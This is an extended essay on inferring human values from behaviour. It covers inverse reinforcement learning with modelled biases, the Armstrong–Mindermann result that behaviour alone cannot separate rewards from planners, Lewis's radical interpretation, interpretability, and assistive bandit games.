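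The town has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, comes to the second doughnut branch on the way and eats there. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to the first branch, which was nearer. A naive discounter would behave this way if she valued the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them at the door. Beth, a sophisticated discounter, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

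In another test, someone made three trips, choosing doughnuts on the first and third and taking Beth's detour to the café on the second. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hard to distinguish from an even split. The walkers were also invented, so the experiment could test only whether the algorithm's inferences match those of human onlookers, who may be wrong.

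When the onlookers knew nothing of Alice's history, they were more likely to say that she didn't know about the nearer branch, or preferred the farther one, than that she gave in to temptation. The algorithm ranked these explanations in much the same way.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is entirely about false beliefs. It assumes that a person plans nearly optimally, but for a world that works differently from the real one. The algorithm first infers the rules of this imagined world by finding rules under which the person's actions on tasks with known goals would have made sense. It then uses those rules to interpret actions whose goal is unknown. If the driver with the six-minute misjudgement takes the coast road while rushing to catch a flight, the view can't be the reason, so an observer can infer the misjudgement from that trip and allow for it on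 ordinary evenings.

One known task isn't enough, because a person who believed that every action leads straight to the goal might do anything. Several tasks with different goals rule that out. In simulations, the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from misguided behaviour. An algorithm that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

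Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play best fit the rules of a slower game. With assistance on, the software worked out where each key press would have sent the craft in that slower game, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real one. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

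The craft also moved 30% more slowly on average, which may by itself have made the game easier. The study tested help with steering, which requires the software to know only where the player wants to go next, and did not check whether the software could recover a real player's reward function.

### Learning the planner from data

These methods require the researcher to know which mistakes to look for, and a wrong guess can mislead the machine. In Shah and colleagues' example of the student who missed the deadline, a machine that attributes the lateness to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that they can enjoy writing it again. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives grounds for more optimism about such errors by deriving a bound on them for biases such as short-sightedness.

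Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan instead of guessing. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. To infer a reward, they adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched the observed behaviour.

Learning both a person's reward and how they plan from their behaviour requires a further assumption, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. One version of the method assumed that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks. Another assumed that the person is close to optimal, and started by training its network to imitate simulated perfect agents. Both also assumed that a person plans the same way in every task.

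The researchers tested the method on simulated people in random mazes. Some were perfect planners and others were hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. There was also a noisy version of each. For every method, the researchers found the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned:

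| Planner used by the observer | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, with 7,000 known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, after a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Perfect | 67.0% |
| Learned, without a near-optimal start | 2.6% |

When the rewards were known, learning helped most for noisy hyperbolic discounters. It obtained about 99% of the maximum reward, compared with 74 to 77% under the Boltzmann assumption.

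The last row of the table matters most for value learning. Without the near-optimal start, the network learned almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes correctly, compared with 64% for the network with the near-optimal start. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the one that had learned less about the reward.

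Shah and colleagues were cautious even about the successful versions, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the network trained with known rewards earned 87%. They judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, and recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human error.

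### Habits and the cost of thinking

A machine can also allow for repeated mistakes without identifying their cause. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, consider someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the reward function, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

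P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A person draws one policy and keeps to it, so each action is evidence about the next.

For the driver, a policy is a fixed probability p of taking the coast road each evening, with its value measured per trip. When β = 1, each policy has a weight proportional to exp(−p). Before seeing any trips, the model gives the coast road a 42% chance. After four coast-road evenings in a row, that chance rises to 81%, while the ordinary Boltzmann model stays at 27%.

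Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their model predicted human players far better than Boltzmann rationality did. It adapted to each player within a game lasting under three minutes, and it matched an imitation model trained on far more human data. But it was given the players' reward function. Four trips on the coast road are evidence of a habit if the driver's reward is known, but otherwise they are also evidence that the driver loves the sea. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model will improve reward inference too, but they didn't test this.

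One explanation for such habits is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, attention and mental effort. On this view, many of their errors come from sensible shortcuts. The derivation of Boltzmann choice from a penalty on effort is a simple case. In IRL, a theory of people's limits might predict their mistakes, so researchers wouldn't have to compile a list of biases.

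Reliance on familiar routines is one source of mistakes that can be modelled explicitly. Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who considers only walking or taking a taxi, because both have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but it doesn't occur to them. A standard algorithm could infer that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan's algorithm models people as choosing between whole routines as well as single actions, and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that could have produced the observed behaviour. It was much better than standard Bayesian IRL at inferring the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. But the method is hard to scale up because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

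Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, build a more general version, which they call inverse bounded rational control. They model a person as maximising

expected reward − a × (cost of deciding) − b × (cost of modelling the world) − c × (cost of updating beliefs)

Each cost grows as the person departs from a default, such as a habitual action or a standard belief about how the world works. Someone with a large value of *a* sticks to habits, and someone with a large value of *c* is slow to take in new evidence. The person's beliefs, as well as their actions, can therefore be biased.

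Jarrett and colleagues ask the analyst to decide which parts of the model to impose and which to learn. An analyst studying doctors might impose the goal of a correct diagnosis and learn how readily each doctor changes their mind. This gives a readable description of how people fall short of a goal the analyst has chosen. Learning the goal as well is harder because, for example, doubling the reward and all three costs leaves behaviour unchanged.

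### Foresight and attention

Older methods mostly give each person a single noise level, discount rate or planning depth, while newer ones let these vary by situation. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed making β a function of the state, so that a person could be careful at one junction and careless at the next. Lerner didn't complete the planned experiments, and conceded that with only one person, the reward and the error parameters are interchangeable. The proposed solution is to observe several people who share a goal but have different weaknesses, though a weakness they all share would still look like part of the goal.

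In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let planning depth vary. They train several planners on one shared reward function. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate of the rewards after that. A second network then learns which planners best match the person in each situation.

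The researchers used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In new episodes of the crossing task, the method's top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a standard IRL method. In the highway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Direct imitation, which infers no reward, was more accurate than both methods, at 68.9% for crossing and 79.4% for overtaking.

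The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, only slightly below the correlation between two runs of the new method. This is partly because Kim and colleagues fit the network that chooses the planning depth only after the reward is final. Letting the modelled foresight vary between situations can therefore improve the predictions but can't correct the reward.

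The researchers also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires, which checks the planner without relying on the reward. More anxious people varied their planning depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task performance.

Attention can vary too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it. Merker and colleagues give each feature i of the task its own rationality parameter:

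P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures the feature, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attend to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour. This creates the same ambiguity as with the two drivers who cared by different amounts, but now it applies to each feature separately, so it can distort the inferred relative weights as well as the overall scale.

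Their robot responds by asking for new demonstrations. It looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them, and uses a language model to screen out those irrelevant to the task. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and gives the new demonstrations more weight when learning about that feature.

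In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible outcomes. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after participants watched the robot's own attempt made it worse by 0.016. The gain is small, and the conditions were favourable, because Merker and colleagues told participants beforehand what to care about and the explanation always named the right feature.

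### More planners, more rewards

Every bias that a planner can include gives an observer another way to explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, where any planner is possible, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observer can't separate the planner from the reward using behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate show that even if the observer knows exactly how a person discounts and how noisy their choices are, the reward can remain too ambiguous to act on.

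The gym example shows how this happens. Suppose the observer knows that a person is a naive hyperbolic discounter with β = 1. If the fee has a utility of −1, exercise −16 and its benefits +30, the person buys a membership 73% of the time and, after buying one, exercises 27% of the time. A second naive discounter, who enjoys buying the membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it, buys and exercises at the same rates.

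A machine designed to help these people without copying their impatience might add up the rewards with no discounting. The first person should then exercise, for a total of 13. The second should buy the membership and go home, for a total of 1, because exercising would reduce it to 0. But the machine can't determine which person it is helping from these two choices, however much data it has on them.

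Exponential discounters don't cause this problem for a machine that discounts at the same rate, because every reward function that fits their noisy choices makes the same policy optimal. To avoid repeating a hyperbolic discounter's mistakes, the machine has to weigh rewards differently from the person. At the gym, the person's choice reveals only half of the later benefit minus the discomfort of exercise, while the machine needs to know the whole benefit minus the discomfort.

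Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discounter discounts the first step of delay exactly as much as the observed person does. The result holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated planners.

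Researchers who model biases can reply that the theorem covers an observer who has only behaviour from one environment, and that their methods use more information. Reddy and colleagues use tasks with known goals, as does one version of Shah and colleagues' method, while Merker and colleagues ask questions. A little extra information can be enough to determine the rewards. In the gym example, suppose the observer also knows that the fee costs the person 1 point. That rules out the second person and determines the other two rewards. The choice at the gym shows that exercise plus half the benefit equals −1, and the decision to buy shows that half the exercise plus a third of the benefit equals 2. Only −16 for exercise and 30 for the benefit satisfy both equations.

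An exponential discounter would have revealed less, because both choices would have depended on the same combination of exercise and benefit. A known bias can therefore make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives another example, in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about which is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But the observer has to know that the person is optimistic. Otherwise, the observer might assume that the person sees the danger realistically, and conclude that the reward is large enough to justify the risk.

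## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The methods in the previous section that recovered a person's reward all relied on some fact or assumption that the person's behaviour didn't supply, such as the goal of a practice task or the cost of a gym membership. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without that help. They otherwise make the observer's job as easy as possible, by assuming that the observer understands the environment perfectly and knows the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Watching the person for longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.

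The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. The two are *compatible* with the policy if the planner produces exactly that policy when given the reward function.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Consider someone who can have cake or salad at lunch and always takes the cake. This planner maps both a love of cake and a hatred of cake to taking the cake, so the diner's behaviour rules out no reward function.

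Watching people in more environments reduces some of the ambiguities described in the first section, but it can't reduce this one, since the policy already covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the result as a case of the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without an extra premise. Bayes' rule meets the same obstacle. To learn from the diner's lunches, an observer needs the probability of the diner's policy under each reward function:

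P(policy | reward) = Σ P(policy | reward, planner) P(planner)

The sum runs over all planners, so the observer must already have a view on how likely people are to plan well or badly.

A machine that acts without such a view risks a large loss. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for machines whose reward signal may be corrupt, that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to a machine that knows only a person's behaviour. The reason is that every reward function R has an opposite, −R, and the machine's regrets under the two always have the same sum:

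regret under R + regret under −R = best possible total of R − worst possible total of R

Suppose salad is worth 1 point to the diner and cake −1. A machine that serves salad has a regret of 0 if these rewards are right and 2 if the true rewards are reversed. Serving cake swaps the two regrets, and tossing a coin makes each of them 1 on average. The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one must be 1 or more.

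Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. They are common in machine learning and usually cause little trouble, because a modest assumption is enough to avoid them. That assumption is usually Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations over complicated ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft thought the regret result added little to the earlier theorem, and saw the argument that Occam's razor doesn't help here as the main contribution.

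### Three simple explanations of a slice of cake

The formal version of Occam's razor measures an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Here, the object is a planner paired with a reward function.

On one sensible account of the diner, cake is worth 4 points when they eat it and −5 later, because of its effect on their health, for a total of −1. Salad is worth 1. But the diner counts later rewards at only half their value, so the cake seems worth 1.5 and the diner takes it. On this account, taking the cake is a mistake, and a helpful machine would serve salad.

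Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that anyone can build from the policy without knowing anything about the diner. They call these pairs degenerate:

- The *indifferent* planner follows the policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for doing anything else.
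- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for doing anything else.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both the reward and the planner negated, and the two negations cancel out. This works for any pair. If p is a planner, then −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Negating both parts of the sensible account gives a diner who dislikes the taste of cake and wants to be unhealthy.

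| Reward function | Planner | What a machine maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Cake 4 now and −5 later, salad 1 | Counts later rewards at half | Salad |
| Zero for everything | Takes the cake regardless | Either |
| Taking cake 1, taking salad 0 | Greedy | Cake |
| Taking cake −1, taking salad 0 | Anti-greedy | Salad |
| Cake −4 now and 5 later, salad −1 | Reverses all signs, then counts later rewards at half | Cake |

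All five rows predict that the diner will choose the cake. The anti-greedy reward ranks salad higher only by luck, because it ranks whatever the diner chooses below the alternatives, whether the choice is good or bad.

The degenerate pairs are simple because a few short instructions can derive them from any compatible pair. Suppose that the shortest program for any compatible pair is a million bits long. One short instruction applies that pair's planner to its reward function to get the policy, and another turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the second instruction is "follow this policy and set all rewards to zero". For the greedy pair, it is a rule that gives 1 point for the policy's action, plus a loop that finds the action with the most points. If the extra instructions take 500 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,500 bits. No compatible pair needs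 fewer than a million, so all three degenerate pairs are within 500 bits of the simplest explanation. Adding two minus signs to a pair also takes few bits, so the opposite of the sensible account is about as simple as the sensible account.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Some also count a program's running time, which seems to penalise the greedy pair because its planner must run the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that if the planner can read the reward function's code, it can recognise the pattern and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in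 some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the diner and every rival takes billions of characters. Translating between two languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be for different pairs of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions add at most a small number of bits, c. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. This seems a minor weakness, because ordinary languages can all express a loop or a minus sign briefly, and the designer of the special language would have to know the right answer beforehand.

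The size of c matters more, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. A difference of only 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another, so two pairs can be of "comparable complexity" and still have very different probabilities. The same reviewer complained that the constant in Armstrong and Mindermann's draft had no upper limit, which would make the group of "simplest" pairs enormous. But a small difference in length is no reason to trust the shorter explanation, which might be the opposite of the sensible one.

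The proofs also don't show that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It could even be the simplest. If a brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture instead that the pair people would endorse is well above the minimum complexity. They say that a full proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

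Their first argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair has to specify how large every bias is. One such bias is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include that difference. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since the diner never makes a mistake in the first two and every action is a mistake in the third. This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, so the conjecture depends on whether the pair contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

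The second argument is that people who look at the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are irrational. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices violate standard decision theory, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the answer depends on who is judging, it reflects the judge as well as the person judged. This is the strongest of the arguments, although it would be weaker if people disagreed only about a few hard cases.

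The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's values from their behaviour and haven't found one. This is weak evidence, since many simple scientific laws also took a very long time to find. The reviewer at first thought the draft's version of this assumption was strong and unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. Even if the conjecture is false, the opposite of the sensible account is still nearly as simple.

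### Normative assumptions

To exclude the degenerate pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what a person values, or what counts as a mistake, that the observer cannot infer from behaviour. Examples are "the diner would rather be healthy" and "people choose roughly what is good for them". Shah and colleagues also made a normative assumption when they initialised their network to plan near-optimally, which helped it learn people's planners.

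People seem to make such assumptions all the time. If the diner took cake every day, complained about their health and promised to stop, most people watching would say that the diner was giving in to temptation. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so these people can't have reached their view from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. Because people often agree in such judgments, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

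The inference is sound but limited. Parents can teach children which acts are mistakes, but a child already needs some assumptions to understand the lesson. However, people can share a wrong assumption. The argument is also in slight tension with the conjecture, which relies on people disagreeing about rationality. The two are consistent if people agree on everyday cases and disagree on difficult ones, but then the shared assumptions may not cover the cases where a machine most needs them.

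*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how many assumptions a machine would need. In the optimistic view, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people often overlook options they have never seen". The machine forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias, and uses them to understand psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, from which it learns the rest.

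The labels have to come first because a text is also behaviour. Without them, a machine could treat a psychology paper as just words that somebody chose to write, and predict the next sentence without taking any of it as information about what people want. This difficulty would remain even if the machine knew every person's policy.

The pessimistic answer is that preferences and biases don't separate so neatly. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has less in common with other biases, such as hindsight bias or racial bias. The moral preference for purity seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. If preferences and biases share the same mechanisms, a few labels won't be enough to distinguish them. The machine's categories will then match the programmers' on the labelled examples but go wrong elsewhere, and making the machine more intelligent won't correct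 this.

A reader of Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The diner might take the cake but approve when a machine serves salad. If a person's preferences are the same in both cases, any difference must come from bias. This could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but it requires assuming which of the two responses is less biased. If the machine treats approval as less biased, a diner who approves of salad only to impress others would mislead it.

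### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an "easy goal inference problem", in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, in any reasonable form, not necessarily a reward function. He considers even this problem wide open. More data or faster computers would therefore not be enough to solve the realistic version.

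Christiano's main argument is that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for models in machine learning, is not enough for a machine to improve on the behaviour it learns from. A perfectly accurate model of the diner takes the cake every day, and a machine that follows it can only imitate the diner. To do better, the machine also needs a way to identify which parts of the diner's behaviour to discard. Christiano concludes that the model of mistakes is "the main affair" and not a detail to add later. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, for example, the network that predicted simulated people better had learned much less about their rewards.

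Christiano also doubts that people are rational agents with some errors added. Evolution shaped a collection of interacting processes that led people to have descendants. "Reproductive success" might be the best principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, but few people would want a machine to maximise that for them. He expects that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of fixed goals will be no easier than describing their behaviour completely. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the problem wasn't well defined.

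He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, their goal is fairly clear and a simple model of error is roughly right. This fits the success of route prediction described earlier. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread well beyond the task.

Real observers don't have Christiano's complete table, and limited data can stop them from predicting an agent's choices even when they know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a competent medical AI that always chooses whichever of two treatments it expects to work better. The observer has seen the effects of both treatments and wants to predict what the AI would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has altered. Two models of the world fit all the data.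 In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI uses and therefore can't predict its choice. In other cases the data rule out some choices, so this observer is less limited than one who knows neither the planner nor the reward.

### Lewis's problem of interpreting Karl

Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1974, David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and trying to work out from this what Karl believes and desires. Lewis called this the problem of radical interpretation, a name he took from Donald Davidson. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains that the physical facts include Karl's body, surroundings and evolutionary ancestry, and what Karl would have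 done in other circumstances. They exclude any description in terms of thoughts or meanings.

Lewis's 1974 paper gives two main principles for assigning beliefs and desires to Karl. The *rationalisation principle* requires that these beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does, meaning that his actual behaviour has at least as high an expected utility as any other way he could have behaved. The *principle of charity* requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. Roughly, he should learn from evidence as we do and share our basic values.

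Suppose Karl is the diner and his beliefs about food are accurate. Taken strictly, the rationalisation principle gives odd results on the five explanations above. It excludes the anti-greedy reward, under which taking the cake is the worst option. It allows the greedy reward, and also the zero reward, since every option then ties for best. It also allows the explanation that Karl wants to be unhealthy, because cake is then his best choice. But it excludes the sensible explanation, that salad is worth more to Karl and he takes the cake anyway.

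Charity counts against the remaining interpretations, in which Karl wants nothing, wants only to do whatever he does, or wants to be ill. In later work, Lewis wrote that everyday psychology limits which basic desires a person can have or lack, and gave a craving for a saucer of mud as an example of an unintelligible one. He also expected that without such limits, matching mental states to their causes and effects would leave their content badly underdetermined. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these limits are normative assumptions.

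The sensible account works only if Karl may act against his own interests. Elliott argues that Lewis always intended to allow this. Lewis held that ordinary people expect each other to be only "near-enough" rational, and he warned interpreters against making people seem too rational. Elliott argues that many critics have misread Lewis, and a common mistake is to think that the right interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. On Elliott's reading, an interpreter can accept that Karl wants to be healthy and sometimes fails to act on that desire.

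For Lewis, a desire is a physical state inside Karl, and it counts as a desire for fame because of the role such states typically play in human beings. It is therefore another misreading to say that Karl's beliefs and desires are only the best summary of his behaviour, a view that Elliott shows Lewis rejected as a form of behaviourism. On Lewis's account, Karl could want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone wouldn't include that desire. Similarly, the diner could have the state that leads most people to choose salad, even though other states always outweigh it in the diner's own case.

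Critics have also supposed that Lewis relied on theorems that derive a person's beliefs and utilities from their preferences, and that an interpreter could read those preferences off the person's choices. Elliott replies that the theorems give a unique answer only under unrealistic conditions, and so actually show that preferences generally don't determine beliefs and desires. Choices don't always reveal preferences either. If Karl is cycling towards another cyclist in the same lane, his first choice might be to change lanes, his second to keep going and let the other cyclist move, and his last to stop. To test whether he prefers keeping going to stopping, an experimenter might block the other lane. But Karl may then realise that the other cyclist can't change lanes either, and stop. Blocking the lane changed his beliefs, so his new choice doesn't show what he preferred before.

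Lewis never worked out his principles in full. He described his theory as a recipe for analyses and accepted that some questions about Karl may have no definite answer. Philosophers can leave such questions open, but a machine serving lunch still has to choose what to serve.

### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem concerns an observer who knows only what a person would do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's version of radical interpretation has the same restriction, but Lewis's doesn't. Lewis's interpreter can also examine the person's brain, and might find processes there that distinguish two explanations of the same behaviour.

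Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and give an example. A poker player holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call.

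Her decision procedure would reveal the difference. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the procedure would know which reward she was pursuing. (Watching her in other hands might also reveal it, but only with the help of normative assumptions.)

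This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents. A variable in a program might be named "chance of winning", but a brain has no such labels, so the observer has to work out which pattern of activity represents the chance of winning and which represents a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols inside a system get their meaning.

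Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not reveal what it wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal forerunner of the theorem first posted in 2017, describes an agent whose whole program is to press button 0 until an outsider presses button X, and then to press button 1 until the outsider presses X again. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0, and X overrides its will like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps X changes what it enjoys. The program is equally consistent with all three. The agent is too simple to have inner parts that could correspond to a wish or a constraint. A human brain has far more structure, so it might contain evidence that this agent lacks.

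Artificial systems allow a direct test because researchers can inspect everything inside them. Chalmers describes a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed the activity for a black piece to represent a white one, the network's moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But the researchers could train the probe only because they already knew where the pieces were. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need to know the system's goals beforehand, and Chalmers notes that the method doesn't obviously extend to goals.

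He concludes that interpreting a mechanism also requires a theory of what gives mental states their content. Most existing theories use one or both of two principles. The first is that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, which works well for perception. The second is that a state's content depends on what it leads the system to do. For desires, this roughly means that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about, provided its beliefs are true. Applied directly to the diner, the second principle implies that the diner wants cake, so it brings back the assumption of rationality that the internal evidence was supposed to replace.

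People manage to interpret each other, so Armstrong also considers finding the part of the brain that does this and copying its method. If that part is easy to isolate, a machine could use it to divide anyone's behaviour into preferences, beliefs and biases. But it may be as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences and biases are with each other. The machine would then need to understand how people interpret minds before it could find the mechanism. In an earlier proposal, published in 2019, Armstrong accepts that some assumptions are unavoidable and starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons that people make in their own mental models.

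## Models that assume less than rationality

A thin model of agency is a compromise between assuming nothing about a person and assuming that they are rational. It assumes enough to rule out some explanations of their behavior, but it does not assume that they pursue a complete and known reward function optimally, or even optimally with some noise.

Each thin model drops or weakens some of the four assumptions from the first section: (1) the person has a fixed and complete reward function, (2) the person knows it, (3) the person pursues it nearly optimally, and (4) the machine knows how the person errs. But a thin model usually recovers less than IRL would if all four assumptions were true.

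### People who are still finding out what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped assumption 2 in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which studies an assistance game where the human initially knows no more about the reward than the machine does. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average payouts, like a row of slot machines, and the player has to find the best one while playing. In each round of the assistive version, the human asks for an option, the machine picks that option or a different one, and the human sees the payout. The machine sees the human's requests but not the payouts.

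If the human already knows the payouts and requests the best option more often than any other, the machine can simply pick whichever option the human has requested most. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Someone learning alone can't do as well, because for some payouts their regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same machine can permanently harm a human who is still learning. Suppose the newly arrived driver from the first section would usually enjoy the coast road more than the motorway, but first tries it in thick fog. The next evening the driver goes back to the motorway. A machine that treats these trips as informed choices soon takes the motorway every time, so the driver never finds out what the coast road is usually like. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret may then never fall to zero. They propose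 that the machine keep trying every option itself, less and less often but without ever stopping, and follow the most common request the rest of the time. Average regret then falls to zero, provided that the human most often asks for whichever option has been most rewarding so far.

They also ran simulations with four options over 50 rounds. One simulated human asked for the best option so far 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. A machine trained on that learning rule raised this human's total reward by 2.13 points, while one built on the assumption that the human already knew the payouts lowered it by 3.95. In a separate test, they estimated the payouts from five of the human's choices. For three of the five learning rules, an estimate that ignored learning was worse than the estimate before seeing any choices.

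One of the easiest humans to help was a poor learner who stuck with an option after a win and switched after a loss. Without help, this human never settles on the best option, but each request shows whether the last round was a win, so the machine can learn which option is best. The pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

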